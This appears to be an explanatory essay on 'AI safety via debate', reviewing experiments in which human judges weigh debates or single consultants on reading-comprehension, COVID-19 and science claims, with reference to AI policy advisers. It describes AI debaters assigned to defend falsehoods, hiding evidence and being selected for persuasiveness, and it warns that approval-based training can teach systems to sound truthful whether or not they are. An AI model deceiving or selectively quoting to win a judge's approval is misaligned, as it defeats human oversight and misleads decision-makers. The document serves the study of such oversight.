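# Debate experiments with human judges, and what they show about policy advice from AI

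## What debate is meant to do for a judge who knows less than the debaters

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which two speakers argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check themselves, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. The speakers are usually AI systems, though some experiments use skilled people instead. The judge is a person or, in cheaper experiments, a weaker AI system.

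A head of government who takes advice from a highly capable AI system is in the judge's position, because the system has more knowledge of economics, law and military history than any government official. Its recommendations are fluent and well supported, and it is hard to tell good advice from advice that only sounds good. Having civil servants check the advice helps only where they know better than the system. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*, the United Arab Emirates has already decided to include a National Artificial Intelligence System in its Council of Ministers as an advisory member from January 2026.

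A single adviser can leave out the other side's case, even one it would readily make if asked. The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026) reports that South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published answers from Gemini, Google's AI assistant, to support his decision to have the heads of two investigative agencies attend Cabinet meetings. Opposition politicians put their own questions to Gemini and published answers that attendance could damage trust in the agencies' independence. One of them accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question"; his office replied that he had only checked facts about the law. The two sets of answers may both be true, since one concerns legal authority and the other public perception, but anyone who saw only one set missed the other case. Debate puts both cases in front of the same judge and lets each side attack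 the other.

### The procedure

In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, two AI systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The winner gets the reward. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, neither side has any reason to leave a damaging falsehood unchallenged.

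"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would choose Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Alaska now looks right, until Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement brings up something the judge had overlooked, so the debate continues, even if the judge already feels sure, until one side sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind and gives up.

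Nobody in this exchange lists everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. The full case for a destination is a tree of points, counterpoints and replies to those, far too large to read. A debate follows one path through the tree. If both sides are strong, each will attack where the other is weakest, and a claim that survives there would probably have survived elsewhere. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go: a novice cannot tell whether a move is good, but can count the score after two strong players have played the game out. (They also give a mathematical version, in which a judge with limited computing power can settle far harder questions through ideal debate than by checking answers directly.)

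The hope is that debate will narrow a policy dispute until the judge can settle it. Suppose a leader asks whether a grain subsidy will lower bread prices by winter. One AI system answers yes. The other answers no, because the mills are already running at full capacity. If the first system disputes that claim, someone can check it by calling the mills.

Irving and colleagues designed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. Once in use, a system that had learned by winning many debates would give its user only its opening answer, without any arguments. A leader could also read the debate before deciding, which is closer to what most people imagine. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the original proposal as "a scheme for safely receiving advice from highly capable AI systems", and both uses fit that description. Both also depend on a judge whose verdicts tend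 to favor the truth.

### The premise

Irving and colleagues base their argument that verdicts will favor the truth on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, a system trained only to win does best by being honest, and a judge can learn from the winner without knowing the subject. They hope training would then reach a Nash equilibrium (a state in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone) where both systems tell the truth as convincingly as they can. If the claim is false, rewarding systems for winning trains them to lie skillfully.

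Debate could plausibly help a judge who knows less than the debaters, because a lie has to be consistent with the other facts, and each claim made to defend it gives the opponent something else to challenge. Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters who can see a photograph that the judge cannot. Alice says, truthfully, that it shows a cat, and that a small rectangle in it contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has claimed that it shows a dog, has to say that the green patch is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice can reveal to the judge.

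The story works because the judge accepts the pixel as decisive. A refutation has to convince a particular judge, and people are prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the opponent may have no reply that convinces the judge. So the premise is partly a claim about judges, and Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in any given setting is an empirical question. They add that one can easily accept it for cats and dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions.

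### How an experiment tests the premise

To test whether judges reach the truth, experimenters choose questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. They give the honest debater the correct answer to defend and the dishonest debater an incorrect one. In the original game, however, each system picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one. Irving and colleagues recommend assigning the answers in experiments, because an honest debater who can beat any liar demonstrates that honesty is the winning strategy.

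An experiment also has to ensure that the judge knows less than the debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used questions about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. Because the events were invented, general knowledge was almost useless to the judges.

If a judge is right in 75 percent of such debates, we can tell whether debate helped only by knowing how often the same judge would have been right without it. The most obvious comparison is to let judges answer unaided. With two options and no knowledge, they will be right about half of the time. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges this way and, where a source text existed, also tested them with access to the whole text. Together these conditions give a rough floor and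 ceiling for accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate, so that the judge's prior belief served as the baseline.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single speaker who argues for one answer. That answer is correct half of the time, and the judge does not know when. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that a judge could receive as much argument and quotation per round as from two debaters. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person questioning one AI system is already in an interaction of this form. In a similar case described in The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), President Trump reportedly asked the chatbot Grok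 in December 2025 how Venezuelans might react if American forces captured their president, and Grok reportedly answered that many would welcome his downfall. The capture went ahead within weeks, though nothing made public so far indicates that Grok's answer decided it.

Consultancy takes the same form as advice from an AI system, but the error rate may differ. Michael and colleagues built consultancy as a worst case of the standard way of training AI assistants, in which people rate a system's answers and the system learns to produce what they rate highly. If raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training teaches the system to sound truthful whether or not it is. The consultant must defend a falsehood half of the time, which makes that danger explicit but also makes the consultant a very bad adviser.

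In a hypothetical example, a judge working alone gets 70 percent of the questions right. The judge is right 90 percent of the time with a consultant defending the correct answer and 30 percent with one defending the incorrect answer, so accuracy under consultancy averages 60 percent. If debate brings the judge to 65 percent, it beats consultancy by five points, but the judge would still have done better with no help. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

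They also tried a fairer version, open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for whichever answer it thinks correct. Their consultants chose correctly on 71 to 88 percent of questions, depending on the type of task, so a judge could do well by agreeing. But the AI judges found the consultants about as convincing when they were wrong as when they were right, and so accepted their errors too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also drops the requirement that consultants sometimes argue for a wrong answer. For a leader whose present adviser is usually right, it is more relevant to compare debate with these versions of consultancy and with the leader's own unaided judgment. Ordinary consultancy is closer to having an adviser who may be working against the leader.

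### Scoring the judge

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the answer key. Hesitant and certain verdicts count the same, but the difference matters greatly if the judge has to act on the result. A minister might run a pilot scheme first if 60 percent sure, but not if 95 percent sure. Many experiments therefore have judges give a probability. Calibration is how closely that stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. When a well-calibrated judge is 70 percent confident, the verdict is correct about 70 percent of the time.

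Two scoring rules combine both qualities in one number. The logarithmic score, which Michael and colleagues used, is the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer. The highest possible score is 0, for a judge who gave the correct answer 100 percent, and a judge who gave it 50 percent scores −1. Michael and colleagues also subtracted 0.05 for every extra round the judge asked for, to discourage long debates. The Brier score, in its simplest form, is the square of the difference between that probability and 1, so lower scores are better and a judge who gave the correct answer 50 percent scores 0.25.

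Two hypothetical judges each answer ten questions and get seven right. The cautious judge reports 70 percent confidence in every answer, and the confident judge reports 95 percent.

| Judge | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Mean logarithmic score (higher is better) | Mean Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70% | 70% | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Confident | 70% | 95% | −1.35 | 0.27 |
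| Coin flip | 50% on average | 50% | −1.00 | 0.25 |

The cautious judge's logarithmic score is 0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3, or −0.88. The confident judge is right far more often than a coin but does worse on both scores, because each of the three errors is penalized so heavily. On the logarithmic score, a single error gets log₂ 0.05, or −4.3. Under either rule, a judge gets the best expected score by reporting his or her actual confidence, so experimenters can take the reported figures fairly seriously.

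### Knowing more and reasoning better

An AI adviser can be ahead of a leader in two ways that call for different experiments. It may have read things the leader has not, which is an information gap, or it may reason better about the same documents, which is a skill gap. In 2018 no AI system reasoned better than people across most subjects, so Irving and colleagues suggested that experimenters create an information gap as a substitute for the skill gap.

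Hiding a text from the judge is a convenient substitute for a gap in skill, but it may make debate look more effective than it is. Debaters who hold a hidden text can close part of the gap by quoting it. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, software marked every genuine quotation, so the judge knew which passages were real. Irving and colleagues treat that kind of guarantee as essential, because nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays covered. When the gap is in skill, debaters have no such passage to quote. If a leader cannot follow the statistical model behind a forecast, a debater has to break the reasoning into steps that the leader can follow, which may not be possible. Kenton and colleagues therefore included mathematics and logic problems in which judge and debaters saw the same material. Carro and colleagues also used no hidden text, and instead had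 a capable AI system argue before people without expertise in the subject. A head of government faces both kinds of gap, often in the same briefing.

No experiment has yet used a head of government as the judge, so the evidence on policy advice is indirect. Controlled experiments can measure whether and how much debate improves judges' accuracy on questions with an answer key. Trials in which debaters exploit the judge's errors, or build arguments whose flaws neither side can find, can reveal failures that good average accuracy hides. Mathematical work shows what a judge could verify under stated assumptions, but not whether people meet them. Most political questions have no answer key, and Michael and colleagues warn that debate might work differently on them. Studies of people who hear both sides of such a question can measure how far opinions move, but seldom whether they move toward a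 better answer. Governments and courts have long used opposing advocates, with real stakes and expertise on both sides, but almost never with a comparison group that decided without them.

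## Experiments in which the judge cannot read the text under debate

Four controlled experiments with human judges take their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. In two experiments from 2022, judges had a few minutes at most to search the text, and written arguments for the competing answers did not help them. In two later experiments, judges never saw the text, and debate helped them a good deal. These later judges were in roughly the position of a minister who must act on a 400-page inquiry report that only the advisers have read.

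### The questions

QuALITY ("Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!") contains multiple-choice questions about magazine articles and short stories, many around 5,000 words long. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes how the dataset was built. People who had read a whole text wrote questions about it, each with four possible answers, and the dataset's makers encouraged them to make the wrong answers tempting. Other people then tried to answer the questions, some with unlimited time to read the text and some with only 45 seconds. They also rated whether each question had a clear answer and named the wrong answer closest to being right.

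The two later debate experiments used only questions that everyone who read at leisure answered correctly and most people who skimmed got wrong. Such questions probably have a definite answer that is hard to find quickly. All four experiments reduced the choices to two, the correct answer and a tempting wrong one.

One question was about an alien ship's main concern. The correct answer is that the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer names bounty hunters as the recipients instead. A writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The opposing writer pointed out that bounty hunters never appear in the story. Both writers quoted the text accurately, but a judge who has not read the story cannot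 easily check that bounty hunters are absent from it.

Most of the stories are science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s, which few judges are likely to have read, so prior knowledge hardly affects the verdicts. Michael and colleagues asked their judges for a probability before each debate, and in 91 percent of debates it was between 45 and 55 percent. Because these judges started with almost no opinion, the experiments cannot show how debate affects a judge who starts with a firm one.

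### Written arguments and a few minutes with the story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers. For each question, a writer read the story and defended one of the two answers, the correct one about half the time. The writer wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and highlighted one to three short passages of the story as evidence. Each time a judge chose the writer's answer, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents for a correct answer or 50 cents for a wrong one, because a wrong answer is harder to defend. The two sides wrote independently and did not reply to each other.

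The judges were 194 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had passed a reading test. They had 90 seconds with the entire story on the screen. In one condition they saw only the story. In another they also saw the passages that the writers on both sides had highlighted, and could click on a passage to jump to it in the story. In the full condition they saw the arguments as well. Every judge alternated between conditions but never saw the same question twice.

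Judge accuracy depended somewhat on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer:

| Why the researchers picked the wrong answer | Story only | Story and passages | Story, passages and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers often chose it | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers found it the most tempting | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

The highlighted passages raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Adding the arguments lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points, though Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect.

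This result is more likely due to many judges distrusting the arguments than to the 90-second time limit. Judges in the full condition typically finished in 57 seconds, and in a pilot a limit of 120 seconds gave almost the same results as one of 60. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said that they had ignored the arguments from the start or had given up on them after finding them misleading. Their distrust was reasonable, since one of the two arguments for every question defended a falsehood. Judges who reported reading the highlighted passages did better than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

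Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because neither writer answered the other. Most of the same team tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), for which professional writers added a rebuttal to each existing argument. The team hired 32 judges for a pilot and kept the 16 who did best. These judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and, as before, had access to the whole story. They judged each question after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals. For comparison, they judged other questions with the story and the highlighted passages but no arguments.

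Judges could also abstain, and the bonuses made this worthwhile for anyone less than 60 percent sure. Without arguments, the judges' final judgments were right 74.8 percent of the time and wrong 17.5 percent, and the rest were abstentions. With arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2 percent of the time and wrong 20.7 percent. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75 percent sure. Errors fell to 13.7 percent without arguments and 13.3 percent with them. Neither the arguments nor the rebuttals had a significant effect on accuracy under either scheme, although an experiment with 16 judges could easily miss a small effect.

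Poorly written arguments do not obviously explain this result. Members of the team read four of the stories and graded the arguments written for them. The average grade was above 7 out of 10, and at least 85 percent of the rebuttals on each side responded to the argument they were meant to answer. The graders noticed that some questions asked for interpretation, such as the mood of a story. On those, both answers were partly defensible and the two sides were about equally convincing. Parrish and colleagues suspect that such questions make reading comprehension an especially hard test for debate.

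### People debating a story that the judge never sees

In an experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judge had no access to the story and saw only the question, the two answers and whatever the debaters chose to write. Nineteen people acted as both debaters and judges: 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning.

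After the judge states an initial probability, both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's. They then take turns writing up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotes that the software certifies as genuine. A typical round can therefore reveal at most 1.8 percent of the story. The judge can question the debaters, and after each round either gives a final verdict or asks for another round, which slightly lowers the judge's score. Since the judge can always continue, a debater who lies has to expect that the opponent will get a chance to reply.

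The software also held back each speech until both debaters had finished. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so a judge could have guessed the answer from the delay alone.

Judge accuracy was 84 percent across 154 debates and 74 percent across 96 consultancies, in which the judge questioned a single speaker. Debates were 68 percent as long as consultancies. Judges settled them in an average of 2.7 rounds, compared with 4 for consultancies, after seeing only 3.5 percent of the story. Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect reader would have matched the answer key only about 92.5 percent of the time, because some of the dataset's answers were disputable. Every judge in the better half reached at least 90 percent.

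The judges' logarithmic score, with a deduction for extra rounds, averaged −0.89 in debate and −1.24 in consultancy, compared with −1 for a coin flip. In consultancy, questioning a possibly dishonest expert made the judges more accurate, but it took so long and led them into so many confident errors that they would have scored better by guessing. Judges were overconfident in debates too. When they were at least 95 percent sure, they were right 88 percent of the time.

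#### What went wrong when judges erred

Michael and colleagues read all of the wrong verdicts, about 25 in each condition, to find the causes. An error could have more than one cause.

In consultancy, 52 percent of the errors occurred because the judge failed to get the decisive passage out of a dishonest consultant. The consultant could quote accurately but leave out the sentence that refuted the claim, and answer the judge's questions evasively. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40 percent of the time.

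Hidden evidence is much less of a problem in debate, because the opponent has read the same story and wants the judge to see whatever the other debater leaves out. In 46 percent of the judges' errors in debate, the honest debater failed to use an important piece of evidence. In 38 percent, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25 percent, the judge stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other's opening statement.

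Michael and colleagues are optimistic about debate because they expect more skilled debaters to make fewer of the mistakes that spoil debates, whereas more skilled consultants should be even better at hiding evidence. The prediction is reasonable, but it rests on about 50 cases, and dishonest debaters would become more skilled too. The researchers acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed the most effective strategies.

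#### GPT-4 as the debater

The same human judges also read debates and consultancies argued by GPT-4, an AI model from OpenAI. The judges' accuracy was 78 percent in debate and 80 percent in consultancy, so debate brought no benefit. GPT-4 used evidence badly. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human speakers did, and 35 percent of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

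GPT-4 was also bad at lying convincingly. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74 percent of the time when it defended the correct one. They could tell which answer to reject when it lied clumsily, but were left in doubt when it argued honestly but weakly. An opponent can add little when the judge already recognizes the false arguments.

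#### Differences between the conditions

The comparison between debate and consultancy was not perfectly controlled. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023, but worked out the consultancy condition only in June and added GPT-4 in July. The participants changed during that time. Some stories and questions also appeared more than once, while the statistical test assumes that every debate is independent. The test put the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance at 4 percent, just below the conventional limit of 5 percent. The researchers made partial corrections for these problems, but the ten-point advantage would be weak evidence on its own.

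### AI systems debating a story that the judge never sees

Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with AI debaters and stricter controls. In most of their debates, GPT-4-Turbo, a successor to GPT-4, argued both sides. Each debate had three rounds, in which both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time. A consultant could write 300 words per round, so judges read about the same amount in both conditions. Software checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

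The company that supplied the judges found 30 people, and the researchers kept 21 based on how well their verdicts agreed with those of other judges and on the quality of their explanations. The researchers deliberately did not select by accuracy, since anyone using debate on questions without known answers could not do so.

These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88 percent of the time with debate and 78 percent with consultancy. On a separate set of 24 questions, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 percent of the time, so the wording alone helped somewhat. Debate made judges who hadn't read the story nearly as accurate as people with the full text, who get 89 percent on the hard questions in QuALITY and would probably do a little better on the ones chosen here.

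Half of the debates and consultancies were interactive, so the judge could comment and ask questions after each round. In the other half, the judge only read a finished transcript. Accuracy in debate was the same either way. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate toward whatever is still unclear. The result would be convenient for busy officials, who could read a debate without taking part in it.

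The judges' confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy than it had been for Michael and colleagues' judges, although they tended to be underconfident. In non-interactive debate, judges were at least 75 percent confident on 65 percent of the questions, and they got 94 percent of those right. Combining several judges' verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent. The judges reached those verdicts separately, so the figure does not apply to a cabinet that discusses a debate before voting.

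Khan and colleagues also examined the wrong verdicts and found much the same pattern. In consultancy, 74 percent of the errors involved evidence that the judge could not get from a dishonest consultant. In debate, 67 percent involved the honest debater choosing poor quotations.

#### Selecting debaters for persuasiveness

If more persuasive debaters mislead judges more often, debate will get worse as AI systems improve. To test this, Khan and colleagues made debaters of different strengths. A debater would draft several versions of its next argument (for example, 16), and another AI system, which could not see the story, would choose the version most likely to convince a judge, without using the answer key. The researchers made 20 debaters by using four language models and varying the amount of selection. These debaters competed in a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo, and each received a chess-style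 rating.

Debaters generally won more often when they were defending the correct answer, and the advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. When the researchers had copies of the same debater argue against each other, stronger debaters led the AI judge to the correct verdict more often. In consultancy, by contrast, selecting for persuasiveness helped consultants more when they were defending a wrong answer, and accuracy fell.

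The tournament used only AI judges, which were less accurate than people throughout (GPT-4-Turbo was right 76 percent of the time with debate and 54 percent with consultancy). But human judges also did worse when the debaters were two weaker systems, one based on Claude 2.1 and the other on GPT-3.5. These debates used different questions, which may explain some of the drop.

The result on persuasiveness calls for caution for two reasons. First, the models had been through the usual training for AI assistants, which discourages lying to some degree, and they often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues worked to reduce this, partly by giving the dishonest debater the most defensible wrong answer, but some of the truth's advantage may have come from the models' reluctance to argue against it. Second, picking the best of 16 drafts selects only mildly for persuasiveness.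 A system trained on a very large number of debates would have far more opportunity to learn what deceives a judge.

The debaters in both experiments were models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1), and the systems now available to governments are far more capable. GPT-4's repetitive quoting therefore does not show that AI systems debate badly, and judges who resisted GPT-4-Turbo's best lies might not resist those of a current system.

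### Why the first two experiments failed and the later two succeeded

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for 5 minutes | Quotations only | Quotations only |
| Arguments from each side | 1 | 2 | 2.7 on average; the judge decides | 3 |
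| Judge can ask questions | No | No | Yes | In half of the debates |
| Judges | 194 online workers | 16, selected from 32 | Drawn from the 19 participants | 21, selected from 30 |
| What debate had to beat | Story with both sides' passages | Story with both sides' passages | One speaker | One speaker, or nothing |
| Difference that debate made | Slightly negative | Slightly negative, not significant | +10 points | +10 points, or +28 |

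Michael and colleagues suggest that debate worked for them because their debates could always continue for another round, because judges could ask questions, and because the story was hidden from the judges. Khan and colleagues' results are evidence against the first two explanations. Their debates always stopped after three rounds, and judges who asked no questions did as well as those who asked some. When Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds with AI judges, accuracy was highest after one or two rounds.

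Better judges do not seem to explain the difference either, since the two-turn experiment kept only the judges who had done best in its pilot and still found no benefit. Feedback also does not separate the failures from the successes. Judges learned how they had done after each question in both experiments by Parrish and colleagues and in the one by Michael and colleagues, while Khan and colleagues gave their judges no feedback after the initial training. Judges with real experience of debating might still benefit more from a debate, but none of the four teams directly compared trained with untrained judges.

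Every experiment included certified quotes in some form. Parrish and colleagues' writers chose their evidence by highlighting it in the story, so those passages were genuine too. Such quotes were much more valuable when the story was hidden, because they were the only facts available to the judge. A judge who has the whole story open can search for a character's name or check what happens on the next page.

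The results probably differ mostly because the comparison groups saw different evidence. In the 2022 experiments, judges in the comparison group already had each side's best evidence. Arguments could help only by adding something to that evidence, and they added nothing. In the later experiments, judges in the comparison group had one side's quotations or none, so debate could help just by supplying the missing quotations. The four results are therefore compatible. Judges may benefit a great deal from evidence chosen by two opponents but hardly at all from the opponents' arguments about it.

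The later debates produced more accurate judgments, but they were not necessarily more informative. Judges who could not open the story were right 84 or 88 percent of the time. In the earlier two-turn debates, judges who could search the story for five minutes and read arguments from both sides were right about 72 percent of the time, or about 78 percent if their abstentions are left out. Michael and colleagues warn against comparing accuracy across experiments, because the selection of questions and the judges' access to the text both changed. They and Khan and colleagues used only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly, which would have removed many of the disputable ones.

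That kind of selection helps debate, and the choice of task does too. Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried debate on ten standard tests in which an AI judge had the same information and abilities as the debaters. On nine of the ten, debate did worse than the best method of having a single model answer. They also had GPT-4 debate in front of a weaker model, Claude 2, which did no better than when it answered alone. They chose QuALITY partly because a judge who lacks the text has to rely on the debaters. The ten-point gain comes from a setting where debate had a good chance of working.

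### How much of the gain could come from quotations alone

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges were right 60 percent of the time with no help, 78 percent with one speaker, and 88 percent with two. The 60 percent figure comes from different questions, so it is not directly comparable with the others. Adding an opponent raised accuracy by ten points, but an opponent contributes both rebuttals and a second set of quotations, and the experiment with human judges does not separate their effects.

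Khan and colleagues tested arguments and quotes separately with an AI judge. When the debaters could argue but not quote, accuracy fell because the dishonest debater could lie more easily. Accuracy was much higher than in the full debate when they could only quote, so letting the debaters explain their evidence mainly helped the side that was wrong. The researchers kept the explanations in their main experiment because they made the debates read more naturally.

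No one has run this test with human judges who cannot see the text, but indirect evidence supports the same conclusion. Of the 16 judges who completed a survey, 81 percent said they relied mostly on quotations to reach a verdict. Badly chosen quotations were the most common cause of error in debate. In the single-turn experiment, human judges gained 4 to 10 points from highlighted passages and nothing further from arguments.

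Quoting more text does not by itself make judges more accurate, however. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, consultants quoted more new text per round than debaters did, and by the end had revealed 5.8 percent of the story against 3.5 percent, yet their judges were right less often. A dishonest consultant can mislead a judge by carefully choosing genuine quotations. More quotations may even make a bad case look stronger. In Parrish and colleagues' single-turn experiment, each extra highlighted passage made judges in the full condition about 4 points more likely to choose the answer it supported.

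Judges may still learn something from arguments that they could not learn from a set of quotations. If one debater makes a damaging claim and the other, who has read the same story, has no answer to it, the judge has a reason to believe the claim without seeing the passage. Michael and colleagues think this is why debaters needed less evidence than consultants to convince a judge. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment had no condition that could confirm it.

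For human judges, the second set of quotations could account for anything from a modest part of the ten points to all of them. To find out, researchers would need a fairly simple experiment in which judges who cannot read the story see only the passages each side chose.

If quotations turned out to account for most of the benefit of debate, the minister with the 400-page report could use a simpler procedure. Two AI systems, assigned opposite conclusions, would each select the passages that best supported their side, and software would confirm that the passages were real. The minister could read both selections in a few minutes, without the rhetoric. But this would work only if both sides accepted a document that contained the answer. Without verified quotations, as Khan and colleagues point out, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was correct, and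 the judge would have no way of finding out.

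## Experiments on factual claims about which judges already hold beliefs

The judges in the reading-comprehension experiments had no opinion about the stories under debate. A head of government who asks about a vaccine mandate or a carbon tax has usually had an opinion for years, and may have defended it in public. Three experiments used judges who were more like this, because they already held beliefs about the claims, but the claims could still be checked against known answers. Two of the three ran full debates. Judge accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points in one and, on the most reliable count, by about 10 in the other. Debate did better than consultancy mainly because fewer judges gave up correct answers. Judges who were sure of a wrong answer usually kept it.

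### Choosing the claims and the judges

It is hard to find questions that have a known answer and that judges care about. Carro and colleagues observe that people tend to have their strongest beliefs on politically divisive subjects, which often have no agreed answer.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19 as a subject that divides the public but that science can partly settle. They took 121 claims from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Another was that the drug hydroxychloroquine consistently improves the prognosis of hospital patients. The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half had mainstream views, and half were skeptics who believed that the virus was man-made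 and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

Judges first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then heard from two debaters or one consultant over three rounds, asking questions throughout, and answered again. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, played every speaker. The researchers supplied web pages to cite, with accurate pages for the true side and misinformation for the false side. Judges could not read the pages, so even a genuine quotation might come from an unreliable page.

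By contrast, Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which most people have only weak beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. No outside experts checked the statements.

Their participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then judged a debate on the narrower question of whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or only funded research into them and then lost interest. People who think such aircraft never worked will tend to choose the second answer. The researchers could therefore compare judges who started with a true belief with those who started with a false one, and they kept the two groups roughly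 equal in size.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words. The dishonest debater had to stick to the false general picture throughout. In the debate about supersonic flight, it argued that a government cannot ban something that does not exist. The honest debater could mention Concorde, but had no certified quotation to prove that Concorde ever flew. The 507 participants each judged one item.

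### Gains in accuracy on COVID-19 claims

Rahman and colleagues collected 448 sessions in each condition:

| Judges | Debate, first → final answer | Consultancy, first → final answer | Gap between final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |

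The 15.2 and 4.7 points that the paper's abstract presents as improvements in accuracy are gaps between debate and consultancy, not gains over the judges' starting point. Compared with judges' first answers, debate raised accuracy by about the same amount in both groups, 6.9 points for mainstream judges and 7 points for skeptics. The gaps differ because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised skeptics' accuracy by 5 points.

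The gap for skeptics is not statistically significant. In the text of the paper, the probability of such a gap arising by chance is given as 20 percent, although a figure caption gives it as below 1 percent. The 20 percent figure is much more consistent with the number of sessions, since a gap of 4.7 points between two sets of about 220 sessions could easily arise by chance. The advantage of debate over consultancy also did not differ significantly between the two groups.

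A more serious problem is that the researchers did not assign judges to the two conditions at random. All 68 judges did consultancy first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges' first answers were only slightly more accurate, so they did not know much more about COVID-19. But careful people with some practice might well have done better in a second round of consultancy too, so part of the ten-point gap may come from the choice of judges. The seven-point rise from first to final answer does not depend on that comparison, but it also comes from judges selected for being careful.

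### Gains in accuracy on science and technology

Carro and colleagues' main result is that debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a change they report as significant. Consultancy did not help, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The appendix lists 92 judges in the debate condition, so the percentages correspond to 38 correct answers before the debate and 53 after it.

Fifty-three correct answers out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing, since 92 people flipping coins would get at least 53 right about 9 percent of the time. The low starting point also makes the rise look bigger, because a group that starts below 50 percent will tend to move toward it if its members guess again. Here, guessing again would have produced about 46 correct answers, which would account for roughly half of the improvement.

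Still, the debates probably helped, though by less than 16 points. Only 23 of the 92 judges changed their answer, and 19 of those changed to the correct one. If a random subset of judges had guessed again, about 59 percent of the changes would have been to the correct answer, because 54 of the 92 had started out wrong. A split as uneven as 19 to 4 would then occur between 1 and 2 percent of the time.

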